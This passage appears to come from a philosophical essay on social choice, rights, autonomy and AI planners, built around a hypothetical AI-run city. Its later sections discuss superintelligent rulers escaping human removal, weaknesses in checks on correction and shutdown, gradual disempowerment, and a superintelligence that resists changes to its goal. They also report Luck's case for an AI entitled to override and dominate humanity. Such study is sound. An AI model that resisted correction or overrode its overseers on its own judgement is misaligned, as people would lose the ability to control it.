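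The same conflict can arise in cases other than the book. Suppose one person has a right over outcomes *x* and *y*, and another has a right over *z* and *w*. If the first ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*, their rights put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*, while unanimity puts *y* above *z* and *w* above *x*, so the four outcomes form a cycle. Defining freedom as the absence of domination doesn't solve the problem. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argued that this kind of freedom is formally so similar to Sen's condition that it leads to a version of the same paradox.

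### Scoring the outcomes

An optimising system gives each outcome a score, and scores can't form a cycle. The system will therefore always find a highest-scoring outcome, but only by breaking one of Sen's conditions. Suppose both people have a welfare of 0 if the book stays unread.

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads (*a*) | −2 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Lewd reads (*b*) | −6 | 7 | 1 | −6 |
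| Nobody reads (*c*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A utilitarian planner makes Prude read a book she hates, and a maximin planner stops Lewd from reading one he likes. Only *b*, where Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, respects both of their rights. But a planner that maximises any score that rises when everyone is better off will never choose *b*, because Prude and Lewd are both better off under *a*, where only Prude reads.

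The designers could subtract points for overriding a right. With a penalty of 8, *a* falls to 0 and *c* to −8, so the planner picks *b*, which scores 1. But both people prefer *a* to *b*. A penalty of 5 wouldn't protect Prude, since *a* would still win with 3.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a general version of this in 2001, which *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) restates. If a score counts anything besides people's welfare, and changes smoothly, it will sometimes rank one outcome above another even though everyone prefers the second. For example, two outcomes might leave each person equally well off, but the first scores higher because only it respects some right. If everyone were slightly better off in the second, by little enough that the first still scored higher, the planner would pick the first even though everyone preferred the second. *Can an AI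 Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out a related result that, under standard assumptions including the weak Pareto principle, the best outcome must maximise a function of welfare alone, and anything else can only break ties.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to the way companies were then training chatbots. People compared a model's answers, and training pushed the model toward the ones they preferred. Mishra concluded that no democratic version of this process could respect every user's private preferences, and recommended building models for narrower groups and publishing the voting rules behind them. Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, doesn't produce a cycle, so the conclusion depends on the theorem. It also depends on everyone getting the same model behaviour. A chatbot that lets each user choose how it talks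 to them can give different people different things, as a school matching program does.

An impossibility theorem shows only that no rule can meet all its conditions for every set of preferences. The preferences that make a rule fail may be rare. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system's whole behaviour as a rule of this kind and proposes measuring how far it meets each condition, not just whether it does. A city could test its planner on residents' actual rankings and count the conflicts. It would probably find few over wall colours and more over who lives next door to whom.

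### Removing options before the ranking

Robert Nozick thought that Sen was wrong to make rights part of how society ranks outcomes. In a passage from 1974 that Mezzetti quotes, Nozick argues that rights instead exclude some outcomes. In his account, people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the outcomes that remain.

In the book example, Prude chooses not to read the book, which removes *a*, and Lewd chooses to read it, which removes *c*. Only *b* is left, so the planner has nothing to decide.

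A planner that treats personal choices as constraints is easy to build, because programs such as Annie, which places refugees, already work with constraints. A city's system could let a nurse choose her hospital and then plan the buses around her choice. It would still maximise welfare, but only among the outcomes that people's choices leave open.

In the example, the constraint reduces total welfare from 8 to 1 and leaves both people worse off. The city would have to accept that its plan will sometimes be worse for everyone than another it could have imposed. It also has to choose rights that people can all exercise at once. Two nurses can each have the right to refuse any post, but they can't both have the right to the same post. Each added right also leaves the planner fewer options. Nozick himself added "if there are any choices left to make!" If every resident could veto any change to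 their street, the planner could do very little about traffic.

### Rights as permitted moves

Nozick's idea led other theorists to describe rights as moves in a game. Suzumura, an economist who helped develop this approach, contrasts it with Sen's, in which a right gives a person power over how society ranks two outcomes. In the game approach, a right leaves the person free to choose among permitted actions, and the outcome depends on what everyone does.

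Geist reports an example by Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura that shows why the difference matters. Kim and Lee each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each dresses without knowing what the other will wear. Kim wants their shirts to match, and Lee wants them to differ.

| Rank | Kim's ranking | Lee's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both white | Kim blue, Lee white |
| 2 | both blue | Kim white, Lee blue |
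| 3 | Kim blue, Lee white | both white |
| 4 | Kim white, Lee blue | both blue |

Suppose Kim and Lee are both cautious, and each avoids the shirt that could lead to their own worst outcome. Kim wears blue and Lee wears white. Kim would have preferred both to wear white, an outcome that differs only in Kim's shirt. By Sen's definition, society has failed to respect Kim's right, although Kim chose freely and nobody interfered.

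Full rights of Sen's kind would conflict with each other here even without the Pareto principle. If both wear white, Lee's right favours Lee switching to blue. Kim's right then favours Kim switching to blue, Lee's favours Lee switching back to white, and Kim's favours Kim doing the same, so both are in white again. Yet two people can both be free to choose their own shirts, and describing rights as permitted moves fits this freedom better.

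It also asks the least of an AI system. To respect the nurse's right to choose a hospital, the system doesn't need to predict her choice or know her reasons. It only has to leave the decision to her and carry it out. The drawback is that permission guarantees nothing about results. Give Prude and Lewd a copy of the book each, and let both decide whether to read. With the same likes and dislikes as before, their welfare is:

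| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | Prude −8, Lewd 17 | Prude −2, Lewd 10 |
| Prude doesn't read | Prude −6, Lewd 7 | Prude 0, Lewd 0 |

Prude is better off not reading and Lewd is better off reading, regardless of what the other does. They end up with payoffs of −6 and 7, though both would prefer −2 and 10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each act sensibly and both do worse than they could have.

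Suzumura (2011) separates the question of how to define rights from the questions of how society realises them and who initially receives which rights. A list of permitted moves answers only the first question. If the AI system writes the list, residents can make every move on it and still not govern themselves jointly.

### Rights that people can give up

Prude and Lewd could escape their dilemma by making a deal. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Geist points out that Prude gets *b*, her worst outcome, if both insist on their rights, and the better outcome *a* if she waives hers. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's version of liberalism as consistent with Sen's other conditions.

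The philosopher G. A. Cohen goes too far when, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), he calls *a* the pair's "joint first preference" and concludes that the Pareto principle requires it. Prude's first preference is *c*. The Pareto principle rules out *b*, but it doesn't choose between *a* and *c*, so Prude's consent would matter.

An AI system could be very good at arranging such deals. It could search thousands of nurses for three who would all gain by exchanging night shifts, or find a family willing to give up its place in a housing queue in return for a larger flat later. But it would have to ask them. In Gibbard's formal version, a waiver follows from people's preferences, so a planner with a record of those preferences could apply it automatically. It could send Prude the book without asking her, on the grounds that she would have agreed. That would save time,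 but it would take away the decision the right was meant to protect.

Such deals also need enforcement. In the game with two copies, Lewd gains by promising not to read and then reading anyway, so somebody would have to monitor what he reads at home. Monitoring is less of a problem for shifts and flats, since employers and landlords already keep records.

Who gains from a deal depends on where the bargaining starts. In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2021) studied players who do as well as they can without harming anyone. They proved that every starting point leads to an efficient result, one that allows no further Pareto improvement, and that any efficient result can be reached from a suitable starting point. A resident with a secure home can hold out for a good offer, while one who depends on the city for next month's rent may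 waive almost anything. Waivers that are fair to both residents would require the kind of independence that Oshana considers part of autonomy.

### Ignoring preferences about other people's lives

A no-harm rule can also restrict freedom if a drop in someone's welfare counts as harm. If Lewd reads a book that would otherwise go unread, Prude's welfare falls by 6, so the rule would let her disapproval stop him. Mill wanted to prevent this. According to *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019), he distinguished people's interests from their preferences, and thought an act could be permissible even if nobody else approved, so long as it didn't damage their interests.

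Mill's principle doesn't identify a best outcome either. If only a person's own reading affects their interests, the principle permits Lewd to pick up the unread book, both to agree that Prude should read it instead, and Prude then to put it down, which leaves the book unread again. A planner who has to choose among these outcomes needs more than a rule about what people may do.

To get a ranking, the planner has to leave nosy preferences out of the score altogether. If the planner counts only how each person's own reading affects them, *a* scores −2, *b* scores 7 and *c* scores 0. Lewd gets the book, and the planner has respected both rights by maximising welfare in the ordinary way.

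A planner can generally do both as long as people's affairs are separate. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) shows that society can grant people the freedom Sen described if each person's welfare depends only on their own part of the world. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) proves a more precise version, in which a planner can respect each person on matters that concern nobody else, follow unanimous preferences between outcomes that are certain, and still rank those outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

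Parikh observes that Sen's example lacks this separation because only one person can have the book. But a second copy wouldn't be enough, as the game above shows, because the preferences have to be separate too.

People often have good reasons to care about other people's personal choices. Parikh mentions a woman who cares how her husband sleeps because he snores on his back. Geist notes that Prude may be worried about what Lewd will do after reading the book. A planner would have to know why people want things, and their choices alone don't reveal this. A parent who ranks a school low may dislike its teaching or may want to keep away from other people's children, and the form would look the same either way. To tell these motives apart, an AI system would have to ask intrusive questions or guess.

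Somebody also has to decide which concerns about other people's choices are nosy. Geist lists homosexuality, pornography and marijuana among the matters that societies have refused to treat as private. If a planner's designers make that decision, they settle a question that citizens have argued about for centuries.

The conflict between personal choice and welfare matters less in most of a city planner's work than the theorem suggests. Nurses care whether a post is vacant, but few have strong feelings about which hospital a stranger prefers. A system could leave such choices to the individual, offer deals that people may refuse, and optimise the rest with little loss of welfare. The loss would be larger in schools and neighbourhoods, where people care a great deal about who else is there. There, the city has to choose openly between satisfying those preferences and protecting the people they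 concern.

### A market that counts autonomy

If people's affairs are separate, a planner may not need to rank whole outcomes, because prices can coordinate people's own choices. By the first welfare theorem, a competitive market leaves no room for a Pareto improvement, provided that everything people care about has a price and nobody can influence prices on their own. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the theorem to an economy in which autonomy affects welfare and AI systems make some of the choices.

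Perrier writes the welfare of person *i* as

*W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *s*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the person's goods, *r*ᵢ is the rights that affect their autonomy, and *s* is the institutional state, which covers shared rules such as those on liability, manipulation and what AI agents may do. For the nurse, *x*ᵢ might include her flat, *r*ᵢ might include her say over her shifts and her right to quit, and *s* might include the law on automated job offers.

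Rights come in three kinds. People can trade priced rights, as when the nurse accepts lower pay to choose her own shifts. Institutions allocate assigned rights, such as a place in a queue. The institutional state guarantees protected rights, which might include the right to quit. An outcome is autonomy-Pareto efficient if, with *s* and all assigned and protected rights held fixed, no feasible alternative makes someone better off and no one worse off, counting autonomy as part of welfare.

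Perrier proves that a market equilibrium is efficient in this sense under seven conditions:

1. Society settles whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does, before trading starts.
2. Every right that affects welfare is priced, assigned or protected.
3. AI agents that choose for people serve those people's welfare, or extra charges lead the agents to choose as if they did.
4. Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs, tastes or autonomy without paying for the effect or being subject to rules about it.
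5. Prices or rules cover the origin, quality and reliability of what people trade, and who is liable for it.
6. Everyone takes prices as given and gets the best combination of goods and rights they can afford.
7. Welfare changes smoothly, and some small change in what a person buys could always make them a little better off.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the nurse and a porter each spend 100, and some alternative would make the nurse better off and the porter no worse off. The nurse's share of it must cost more than 100, say 101, or she would have bought it already. The porter's share must cost at least 100, because otherwise he could have spent the difference on something slightly better than what he has. Together, the shares cost at least 201. But in equilibrium, nothing the economy can produce is worth more than 200 at current prices, so the alternative isn't feasible.

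Holding protected rights fixed excludes certain bargains from this comparison. Suppose a man would sell his right to quit for a large sum, and an employer would gladly pay it. Their deal might otherwise count as a Pareto improvement that the market had missed, but the restriction removes it from the alternatives. By excluding such deals, Perrier in effect builds Nozick's solution into the definition of efficiency.

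The restriction also limits what the theorem can show. An economy in which nobody may refuse a job could be autonomy-Pareto efficient, because it would be compared only with alternatives that have the same ban. Perrier notes that an efficient outcome under one institutional state may be worse than an outcome possible under another. An efficient outcome can also leave autonomy unequally distributed. For example, if workers have to pay to choose their shifts, a surgeon may easily afford it while a cleaner can't.

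Perrier avoids Sen's paradox in a similar way. Each person's welfare depends only on their own goods and rights and on the shared institutions, so Prude's dislike of Lewd's reading doesn't count. The theorem shows that markets and autonomy are compatible if people don't care about each other's private choices, but it assumes that condition rather than proving it.

### When someone else does the choosing

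The proof assumes that the nurse would have bought anything better that she could afford. That may be false if an AI agent does her shopping. Suppose the agent can rent her either of two flats at the same price. It estimates her welfare *W* with a score *U*, whose error is *D* = *U* − *W*.

| Flat | Her welfare *W* | Agent's score *U* | Error *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near her friends | 9 | 8 | −1 |
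| Near the hospital | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

The agent picks the flat near the hospital, and she loses 1. Perrier shows that such a loss can't exceed the error on the agent's choice minus the error on the best choice (here 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5), and therefore can't exceed twice the largest error (here 2). An agent whose error on every option is small can do only limited damage. But the bound requires *U* and *W* to be on the same scale, and *W* can't be measured directly. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the final error is the sum of the changes along the way.

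When an agent is unfaithful, people can no longer infer from a working market that nobody could be better off. The outcome isn't necessarily wasteful, since the agent may happen to choose well. Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of what the agent is trying to maximise.

Manipulation breaks the same step of the proof. Suppose a company persuades the nurse to want a longer commute and then sells her a car. She has bought the best thing she could afford by her new tastes, but perhaps not by her old ones. Perrier proposes charging the company for the effect on her welfare. To set the charge, a regulator would have to decide whether to measure that effect by her old tastes or her new ones, the same difficulty that arose with her emergency shifts.

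In a second paper, Perrier (2026) examines whether a city could correct an unequal result by giving people money. The second welfare theorem implies that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. The city could then give the cleaner enough money to buy a say over her shifts. But this approach fails for rights that no payment can replace. If no sum would make up for losing the right to leave a job, the city has to assign or protect that right directly.

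Timing also matters. Suppose the city announces its prices and grants in January, pays the grants in February, and opens the market in March. If a company changes people's tastes between January and March, they may reject the outcome the city had planned for, even though the prices and grants haven't changed. Perrier's proof covers only the standard way of finding suitable prices, so another method might still work.

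Both papers take the institutional state *s* as given. It includes the rules about which rights people may sell, what agents owe their users and how far companies may go in persuading customers. The theorems apply equally whether residents voted for those rules or an AI system imposed them.

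## Are people free under a ruler that always serves them well?

Suppose an AI system did impose the city's rules, and the rules were good. It sets sensible tolls, protects the right to quit a job, and lets residents choose their own hospitals and schools. The nurse has the post she wanted and earns more than before. The rules serve her welfare and leave her plenty of options. But the system still has great power over her, she is expected to obey it, and she had no part in making its rules.

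### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit revived an old republican account of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody dominates them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition, on which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces those who interfere to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A speed limit restricts drivers without dominating them if they can challenge it and officials have to answer their challenges. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, recalls Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases. The rider still dominates the horse, because the horse can do this only while the rider allows it.

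By this standard, the nurse is unfree even on a day when she does everything she wants. She was able to choose her hospital this year because the system let her, and it could take that choice away next year.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human and well disposed towards people. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if people were lucky, such machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. An AI that interfered only when this served people's interests would be like a benevolent dictator, whose subjects can't resist a decision they think is wrong. Consulting people and carrying out what they decide wouldn't be enough either, because Pettit requires that citizens be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing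 it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow one. Sparrow adds that even if its makers guaranteed that it would never want to harm anyone, it could still harm people if it did want to, so they would remain subject to its will.

This last answer is the least secure, because Sparrow accepts that people might stay free if the AI's design made it impossible for it to act against their interests, and that seems hard to distinguish from a perfect guarantee about its motives. Sparrow's remaining doubts are mostly practical. Engineers may be unable to build such limits, and fixed motives would make permanent any mistake in the AI's understanding of people's interests.

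Somebody would also have to choose the limits. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) offers a test of who holds power in an automated system. If its designers or operators keep effective control, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If nobody effectively controls the system, and it can substantially affect people and could act otherwise, it very likely has power of its own. If a city's AI planner had hardwired limits, residents would be subject to whoever set them. A company that could rewrite those limits next year would dominate the residents much as an absolute king dominates his subjects.

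Luck replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much, because every step still holds if God replaces the AI. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free agent, whose goodness follows from these properties. Such a God would interfere only for the best and might consult people first. But people couldn't overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal, which is Pettit's everyday test for domination. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. People who want God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, have to reject one of its premises.

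Luck rejects the premise that people should want complete freedom, and compares two futures. In one, an AI that can never act against human interests helps humanity grow rich, decadent and fearful, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is right, and it stops people from doing this. Luck considers the second future better, even though the AI dominates humanity. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck concludes that people should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so.

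A republican could accept the conclusion about God. The example of the two futures is harder to dismiss, but it only supports a power to prevent atrocities, which a ruler could have without any power over where a nurse works. Parents also lose most of their power as their children grow up, whereas an AI system's advantage over people may grow. Luck's conclusion depends on the ruler having the right motives, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would have them. Luck and Sparrow agree that people under such a ruler would be less free, but disagree about whether this must be bad.

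### Does anyone have to obey?

Authority is a right to be obeyed, and a ruler could have it without much power. A robber with a gun has power over a shopkeeper but no right to the money. *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (Wolff, 1970) defines a state as a group of persons with supreme authority over a territory or population. Wolff argues that no state can be legitimate, because people have a duty to decide for themselves what is right. Vallicella's *Notes on Anarchism II* quotes him as describing autonomy as "the refusal to be ruled". An autonomous person may do what an official says, but not because the official said it. On a sinking ship, Wolff might follow the captain's orders because confusion would lead to deaths, but he would regard this as his own decision, not obedience.

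According to University of California Press's summary of *In Defense of Anarchism*, Wolff also holds that autonomy is inalienable. If so, residents couldn't give an AI system authority over them even by a unanimous vote. But this argument counts equally against parliaments, so it doesn't help in choosing between them and an AI ruler. Vallicella objects that the argument would also forbid people to submit to anyone they had good reason to think morally superior. Other anarchists make a narrower claim. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* refers to A. John Simmons's distinction between *a priori* anarchism, which holds that no state could be legitimate, and *a posteriori* anarchism, which holds only that existing states aren't. An *a posteriori* anarchist would have to judge an AI ruler by what it did and how it came to power.

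Joseph Raz thought that obeying could be a way of acting on one's own reasons. He called this the service conception of authority, which he revised and defended in *The Problem of Authority*. On this view, a directive binds someone if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying it than by trying to follow them directly.

Suppose a nurse has to choose between two doses for each patient, and only one is right. She picks the right dose 90 times in 100, and a computer system picks it 98 times. If she follows the system only when she agrees with it, she gives the dose she would have given anyway and is still right 90 times. Unless she can tell when the system is mistaken, she can do better only by following its instructions instead of her own judgement. She chooses carefully because she wants to treat her patients well, and that is then a reason to obey the system.

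This condition requires neither votes nor consent, and it seems to favour rule by AI. The condition applies separately to each person and subject, so a pharmacologist who knows more about a drug than the regulator may have no duty to follow its advice about that drug, although her neighbour does. An AI system that outperformed every specialist would remove such exemptions, and its authority would grow as it improved. On transport, tax and public health, it could have a better claim to obedience than any existing government.

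Raz adds a second condition, that a directive binds only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Even if the city's system could predict happy marriages better than the nurse, it would have no authority to choose her husband. The same is plausibly true of friendship and religion, and perhaps of her choice of career.

How many decisions people keep for themselves depends on how they weigh the importance of deciding against the harm their mistakes would do. If the importance has to outweigh the harm, people will keep fewer decisions as AI improves, because they will lose more by not leaving each one to the AI. People could instead keep certain decisions however much harm their mistakes might do. The number of those decisions would not shrink as AI improves, but somebody would have to say which ones they are.

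The exception also protects individual choices more clearly than collective ones. A resident with one vote among 100,000 hardly decides a toll for herself. To protect joint self-rule, the exception would have to cover matters that a community should settle for itself even if it settles them badly. Some of Raz's critics think his theory overlooks a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, which political authority needs. Raz considers whether consent, or people's identification with their community, could create such a bond.

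People also need to know whether obeying helps them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that this means comparing a ruler's record with what would have happened without that ruler. The comparison becomes difficult once the ruler has reshaped the conditions it works in. A ruler that understood its overseers' measures better than they did could also influence those measures. A hospital can check a dosing system against patients' recoveries, but a city has no equally clear test of whether its school policy was right.

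### The expert and the boss

Raz holds that knowing better can be enough to give someone authority. The philosopher David Estlund calls this kind of inference the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he replies to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that voters are irrational about economics and that society should rely less on democracy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund asks. He grants that economists might know best, but argues that a further premise is needed to show that they have a right to rule.

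Caplan answered that majorities boss people too. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed and said that some bosses can be legitimate. He denied only that "I know best" is a good enough reason to rule, since it wouldn't justify rule by his mother or the Pope even if they did know best. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that knowing best seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us".

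Equality gives democrats a better argument than numbers do. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) argues that people should obey a democratic law because everyone had an equal say in it, and disobeying it fails to respect the others as equals. This is a strong argument against giving economists extra votes, but a weaker one against an AI ruler without human operators, because all citizens would then be equal in having no say. Democrats also have to explain why people should have any say at all.

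In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter connects Estlund's objection to Stephen Darwall's criticism of Raz. In Darwall's view, an expert's claim depends on reasons that hold from anyone's standpoint, while authority depends on what people can demand of one another. A forecaster who predicts rain gives walkers a reason to take a coat, but a walker who ignores the forecast and gets wet hasn't wronged the forecaster. Similarly, an AI system could be right about the best hospital for a nurse without her owing it anything.

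In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do. His test is whether a claim to expertise is generally acceptable, leaving aside people who are simply crazy. Caplan thinks this comes close to assuming that democracy is right. The test might also permit rule by an AI. An AI system's record could convince nearly everyone that it was the best judge of which bus timetable would save the most time, but residents could still reasonably reject its judgement about how much output to give up for equality. If they came to accept its expertise on both, Estlund's objection to rule by experts would be much weaker.

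### Laws of one's own making

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that people are free when they obey a law they have made for themselves. This gives them a reason to want a say even if someone else knows best. He thought the best laws would need a lawgiver resembling an ideal AI planner, a superior intelligence that understood all human passions but felt none of them, and whose happiness didn't depend on the people it helped. The lawgiver could draft laws, but only the people could enact them, and they couldn't transfer that power even to representatives. He therefore thought the English were free only while they were electing Parliament.

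Slater reaches a similar division of work through a thought experiment about an AI system called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. Landru drafts policies from data on what the whole population wants, and people agree that its policies are far better than the politicians' own. The politicians begin to copy them. When one politician departs from Landru's advice, with bad results, the public is outraged. Citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru make all policy.

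Slater argues that even if Landru governs well and responds to people's wishes, its society still lacks authorisation. An employer could reasonably feel wronged by an assistant who ordered new furniture without being asked, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture later. If the employer had told the assistant to decide such things, the assistant would have done no wrong, but the employer still wouldn't have made the decision.

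Authorisation makes a society's decisions its own only if it is regular and informed. It must be regular because autonomy concerns how a life or a society goes over time. Slater doubts that a vote on Landru every fifty years would be enough, but doesn't set an exact interval. The public must also be informed, because people can't properly take responsibility for policies when they know nothing about them or the reasons for them. Landru would therefore have to explain its proposals in terms that at least some people could understand and pass on to others. If it did so and the public voted on the proposals, Slater would let it write the laws.

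The argument treats a society's autonomy as similar to a person's, but members of a society can be outvoted. A resident who votes against a toll still has to pay it. Rousseau held that such people were mistaken about the general will, the common interest that the vote was meant to find. Wolff thought that only unanimous direct democracy fully avoided the problem. Slater's conditions are also hard for ordinary governments to meet, because voters choose a parliament every few years and know little about most of the laws it passes. An AI system that drafted clear proposals for regular votes could give citizens more authorship than they have now, while Landru after the referendum would give them almost none.

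### Powers that people already live under

Defenders of AI rule can point out that most people already live under powers they can't remove. Citizens can't dismiss a constitutional judge or the head of the central bank. Workers can't vote out their employer, and a voter on the losing side can't remove the majority. If an AI ruler is unacceptable because people can't remove it, these powers might seem unacceptable too.

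Republicans can partly agree. They have reason to object to an employer's unchecked power, as Elizabeth Anderson does, and the same reason applies to a majority that outvotes the same minority every time. Where majorities shift, people who lose one vote can hope to win a later one. The institutions also differ in how much power they have. Lazar measures one agent's power over others by its degree (how large the effects are), its scope (how much of life they cover) and its concentration (how many people are subject to them). An employer can affect a worker's life greatly but usually governs fewer people than a state, and some workers can leave. A central bank affects nearly everyone, but through a narrow set of decisions. A planner that assigned jobs, schools and housing for a whole city would score high on all three measures.

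Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that those who govern through algorithms need justified ends, legitimate procedures and the authority to govern. Benevolence provides only justified ends, whereas a central bank at least has a legal mandate and procedures that legislators can change.

Rost compares existing institutions with a hypothetical superintelligent authority on six requirements. Rost generously assumes that the AI tries to do its job, that the constitution limits it to certain matters, and that its mandate needs renewal by human institutions, which may also suspend or dissolve it.

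| Requirement | Existing example | What limits its power | Rost's view of the AI's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk scores in Wisconsin criminal courts | Scores may inform a sentence but not determine it | Needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | They publish minutes, testify to legislators and depend on political appointments | Depends on technical progress |
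| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | Six-month terms and social pressure to step down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | European Commission | Courts, member states and the European Parliament can contest its acts | Needs new political theory |
| Limited scope | EU subsidiarity rules | National parliaments can force a review of a proposal | Better design might help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation since 2008 | Several bodies share the work | Better design might help |

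The existing institutions have serious weaknesses. In 2012, twelve national parliaments challenged an EU proposal on collective action by workers, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said the proposal lacked support among member states' governments, and the rules would have let it go ahead despite the challenge. In the Wisconsin case, the developer of the risk scores kept its method secret, and so did the supplier of Houston's teacher scores.

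Rost's main finding is that the checks on a superintelligence could all fail together, because they would all depend on the same overseers' ability to evaluate something far more capable than themselves. Checks on a central bank can work separately. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its officials and replace them, because they and their economists understand enough to judge the results. Suppose each of three checks misses one abuse in ten. All three would miss the same abuse only once in a thousand times if they failed independently, but could miss it once in ten if they failed for the same reason.

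Publishing a superintelligence's reasoning might not help, because people might be unable to follow it. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people could follow if they had access to it, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. A court could publish the method behind a secret risk score, and a patient reader can work through a judge's 200-page opinion.

The AI's limited mandate might not last either. Legislatures could keep voting to give it more work because it did the existing work well. In a crisis, it could exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards. Problems such as housing and transport also overlap, which makes boundaries hard to draw. Residents could approve every extension and end up with little left to decide.

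Rost anticipates the objection that such a ruler was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory, and answers that existing institutions get mixed results on them. The answer is only partial, because Rost illustrates each requirement with a single institution, doesn't test any institution on all six, and leaves out employers and majorities. The comparison does identify a relevant difference between powerful institutions that their overseers can understand and those they can't. A city planner whose forecasts auditors could check would be closer to a central bank. Rost suggests limiting a superintelligence to areas where people can judge its results, and using several systems to check one another.

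### When institutions no longer need people

People can also restrain their rulers because the rulers need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and employers need staff. When nurses strike, hospital managers have to respond even if they don't care about the nurses. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, institutions lose one of their reasons to serve people, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans a coup.

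A state that taxed automated companies would depend less on its citizens' incomes, and one with automated police and armed forces wouldn't need their consent to enforce its rules. Each change could also speed up the others. Companies that earned more from AI could spend more on influencing the law, and governments could then favour automation over employment. Citizens could still vote, but they would have fewer ways to make a government respect the result.

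*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* applies a similar argument to a superintelligence that does what its controllers want. Liberal democracy relies on a balance of power, and whoever controlled such a system could defeat any opposition, so democracy would survive only if they allowed it. The essay describes two ways to avoid this outcome. AI might progress slowly enough, and spread widely enough, that no new system could overpower all the earlier ones. Or developers might build a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses orders to end it. But such a system would have to resist changes to that goal, so nobody could correct a mistake in how its makers had defined democracy.

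A reader commented under the essay that the inventors of the atomic bomb didn't use it to seize power. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a government with atomic bombs still needs people to grow its food, collect its taxes and staff its offices, while one with sufficiently capable AI might not.

Institutions have reasons to serve people besides needing them. Many countries pay pensions to people who have stopped working and will never fight in a war. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them after oil revenue made the state less dependent on ordinary taxes. But pensioners have votes, legal rights and relatives who still work, and Norway's oil industry never replaced most of its workforce. Residents of the AI-directed city would have less power to win such protections if they waited until the city no longer needed their work.

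## Can autonomy be written into what an AI system maximises?

Residents who still have some bargaining power could demand changes to the AI system itself. Its designers could give autonomy a weight in the welfare score, require the system to leave people a minimum amount of it, or make autonomy the objective. Suppose a planner can run the city's labour market in four ways, each offering the nurse a different number of jobs. The planner can coordinate more closely when it offers her fewer jobs, so her welfare is higher. Each doubling of the number of jobs adds one unit of autonomy.

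| Jobs offered | Autonomy | Welfare | Welfare + 4 × autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 22 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

A planner that maximises only welfare offers her one job. If it must also offer everyone at least two jobs, it offers her two. A planner that maximises the weighted total in the last column offers her four, and one that maximises autonomy offers her eight, although adding the last four reduces her welfare by more than half.

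The designs also give different results as the AI improves. Suppose the planner learns to match people so well that a single assigned job is worth 30 to her. The weighted planner offers no choice, because 30 is more than 22. The constrained planner still offers two jobs, but it would never give up welfare to add a third. Like Nozick's constraints, it will also sometimes rule out a plan that everyone prefers. A planner that maximises autonomy ignores the improvement.

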